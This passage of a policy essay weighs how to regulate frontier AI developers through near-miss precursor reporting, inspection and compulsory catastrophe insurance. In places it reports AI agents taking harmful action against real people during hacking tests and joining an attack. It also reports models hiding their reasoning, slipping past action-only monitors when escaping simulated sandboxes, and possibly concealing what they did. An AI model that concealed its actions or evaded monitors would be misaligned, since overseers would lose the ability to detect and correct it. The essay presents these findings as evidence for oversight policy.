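In the running example, a precursor would be a case where a user got past safeguard A and only safeguard B stopped them. A developer could count such cases. If each safeguard lets through one attempt in 100, and their failures are independent, both fail once in 10,000 attempts. But someone skilled enough to get past A is more likely than most people to get past B. If B stops only half of those who get past A, both fail once in 200 attempts. Without data on these near misses, the developer could easily believe the rate was one in 10,000 when it was one in 200.

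Some organisations already treat AI incidents this way. In August 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, reported that agents in one of its hacking tests had taken sustained action against real people. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the institute paused its riskiest hacking tests, restricted the agents' internet access, and began to monitor tests as they ran. AISI was ready to resume most of the work by 1 October. The Hugging Face break-in was a more serious precursor.

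One difficulty is that there is no agreement on what to measure. *A five-layer framework for AI governance* (2025) notes that the main public databases of AI incidents are voluntary and use different definitions, so a rise in recorded incidents could reflect a broader definition. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews a proposal by Ortega that would have developers decide in advance which events they must report. That would help, although a developer that drew up its own list could leave out the most embarrassing events.

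Even a complete list would not provide the probabilities. Nuclear engineers know how often a diesel generator fails to start because they have watched thousands of attempts. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) says that the analysis of AI incidents is at an early stage and that collecting reports does not by itself reduce risk. It cites Mylius's attempt to use language models to infer the likely causes of incidents from written reports, but this does not measure how often failures occur.

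Capability tests provide some of the missing evidence. They can show that a model helps novices with laboratory work, which is one step towards a catastrophe, but not how many people will try to misuse the model or how often its safeguards will fail.

Companies also have reasons not to report. SB 53 mostly requires reports after somebody has been hurt, so companies don't have to report most precursors. The White House's stern response to Anthropic's disclosure of the visa applications may discourage voluntary reports.

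Aviation has a better system. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* says that NASA collects confidential safety reports on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration, and that some aviation reporting systems offer limited immunity from enforcement. *Beyond Training* (2026) adds that airlines, regulators and accident investigators are separate bodies. It argues that without this separation, operators tend to suppress reports and regulators to politicise them. American AI regulation has no equivalent of the independent accident investigator. METR investigated the Hugging Face break-in, but it had no legal right to do so.

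The last difficulty is that an AI agent may be able to conceal what it has done. This has no nuclear equivalent, since a reactor cannot conceal that it has shut down. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) tracked the properties that allow a monitor to catch an agent doing something undesirable. Many of these properties are weakening, some faster than the researchers expected.

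AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning, and that they have become better at controlling what their reasoning reveals when asked to. When AISI told models to escape from weak simulated sandboxes, recent ones more often got past a monitor that saw only their actions. A fall in reported incidents could therefore mean either that models behave better or that monitors catch less.

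This weakens precursors as evidence of safety much more than as evidence of danger. Seven hundred agents joining an attack is alarming even if many other incidents went unnoticed, but a year with few reported incidents is reassuring only if the monitors would have detected more had they occurred.

### Losses larger than the company

Making a developer liable for any catastrophe it caused would give it a reason to plan well even if nobody could check its plans. However, a company cannot pay out more than it owns, which limits this incentive.

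Suppose a developer has assets of $50 billion and runs a 1% risk each year of a catastrophe that would cost $1 trillion. The expected harm is $10 billion a year, but the developer's own expected loss is only $500 million. A precaution that cost $2 billion a year and halved the risk would save the public $5 billion a year on average but the developer only $250 million, so a developer that cared only about money would not take it.

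Economists call such a company "judgment-proof", and the usual remedy is compulsory insurance. The insurer charges a premium that reflects the risk, so a careless company pays more every year rather than only after it is bankrupt. But insurance can also make companies less careful, because the insurer pays for the damage. It reduces harm only if the insurer does enough to offset this, for instance by inspecting its customers or refusing to cover the reckless ones.

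Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, asks whether this would help with frontier AI. Trout estimates that commercial insurers could cover at most about $20 billion for one company. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft could pay a liability of that size without going bankrupt, but smaller companies such as Mistral and Cohere plausibly could not. In mid-2025 it was unclear whether OpenAI and Anthropic could, because that depended on whether investors would put in more money after a disaster. Both have grown a great deal since.

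This finding contradicts earlier work by Trout and by Gabriel Weil, another scholar of AI liability, which had treated limited assets as the industry's main problem. Trout now thinks other things distort large developers' decisions more:

- they are racing for a market that their leaders believe will decide the future of humanity;
- safety research is expensive at the start, and rivals share the benefits;
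- one company's accident would damage the reputation of them all;
- founders of young companies tend to be overconfident.

Trout doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would behave much differently if OpenAI and xAI had to keep $20 billion in cash in case of an accident. That seems right, but it is only an intuition.

An insurer could correct some of these distortions. American car insurers jointly fund an institute that rates how well vehicles protect people in a crash, and an AI insurer could likewise pay for safety research that no single developer would fund. Trout proposes that the law make developers insure against catastrophic accidents, preferably through one specialised insurer that they own together, as nuclear operators do. His proposal would bar developers from insuring themselves through a subsidiary. Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks and could benefit from the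 proposal, though it did not fund the research.

The $20 billion used in the test is the most that insurers can pay, and a catastrophe could do far more damage. Every developer is judgment-proof against a pandemic that costs trillions. In the earlier calculation, adding $20 billion of cover would raise what the developer saves by taking the precaution from $250 million to $350 million a year, still far less than the precaution's $2 billion cost. Trout's conclusion that limited assets matter less than racing is therefore convincing for accidents that insurers could cover, but not for the largest catastrophes.

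Insurance also does not remove the need to judge plans. An insurer that charges careless developers too little will look profitable until the first disaster, and competing insurers have sometimes cut their prices too far to win business. A single insurer would avoid that competition, but it would still need test results and reports of near misses to set its premiums. Trout also limits the case for insurance to accidents, not deliberate attacks and misuse. An insurer could do more to make developers isolate their models during testing than to stop the weapon in the running example.

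### Which premises survive

| Premise | Verdict |
|---|---|
| A regulator cannot measure how close a developer has come to a catastrophe | Largely true, though precursors give partial evidence |
| It therefore cannot set a performance standard | True for catastrophes, but it could set one for safeguards, such as how long they must withstand expert attack |
| Only the developer knows its systems well enough | True only while outsiders lack access |
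| Self-regulation needs somebody who can see shirking | True, but they can look at conduct and near misses, as INPO's inspectors do |
| Careless and careful developers look the same until a catastrophe | Largely true for the public, but not for an inspector with the test results and incident records |
| Nobody can tell a good plan from a bad one | False if a supervisor has enough access and expertise |

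The argument for planning duties still holds, in a weaker form. Nobody can measure the risk of catastrophe directly, so the law has to regulate what developers do to prevent it, and developers know a great deal that officials need. The argument against planning duties is decisive only when nobody supervises them, because a developer that writes its own plan, applies it in private and reports only disasters can be careless for decades without anyone finding out.

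The nuclear figures support this. Eight of the ten precursors in 2024 came from inspection findings, even though the law already requires plants to report events. An AI law that relied on developers' plans would also need both reporting and inspection. In the running example, the developer would have to report every known failure of safeguard A, even if B held, and officials would need to be able to search the records for failures the developer had missed.
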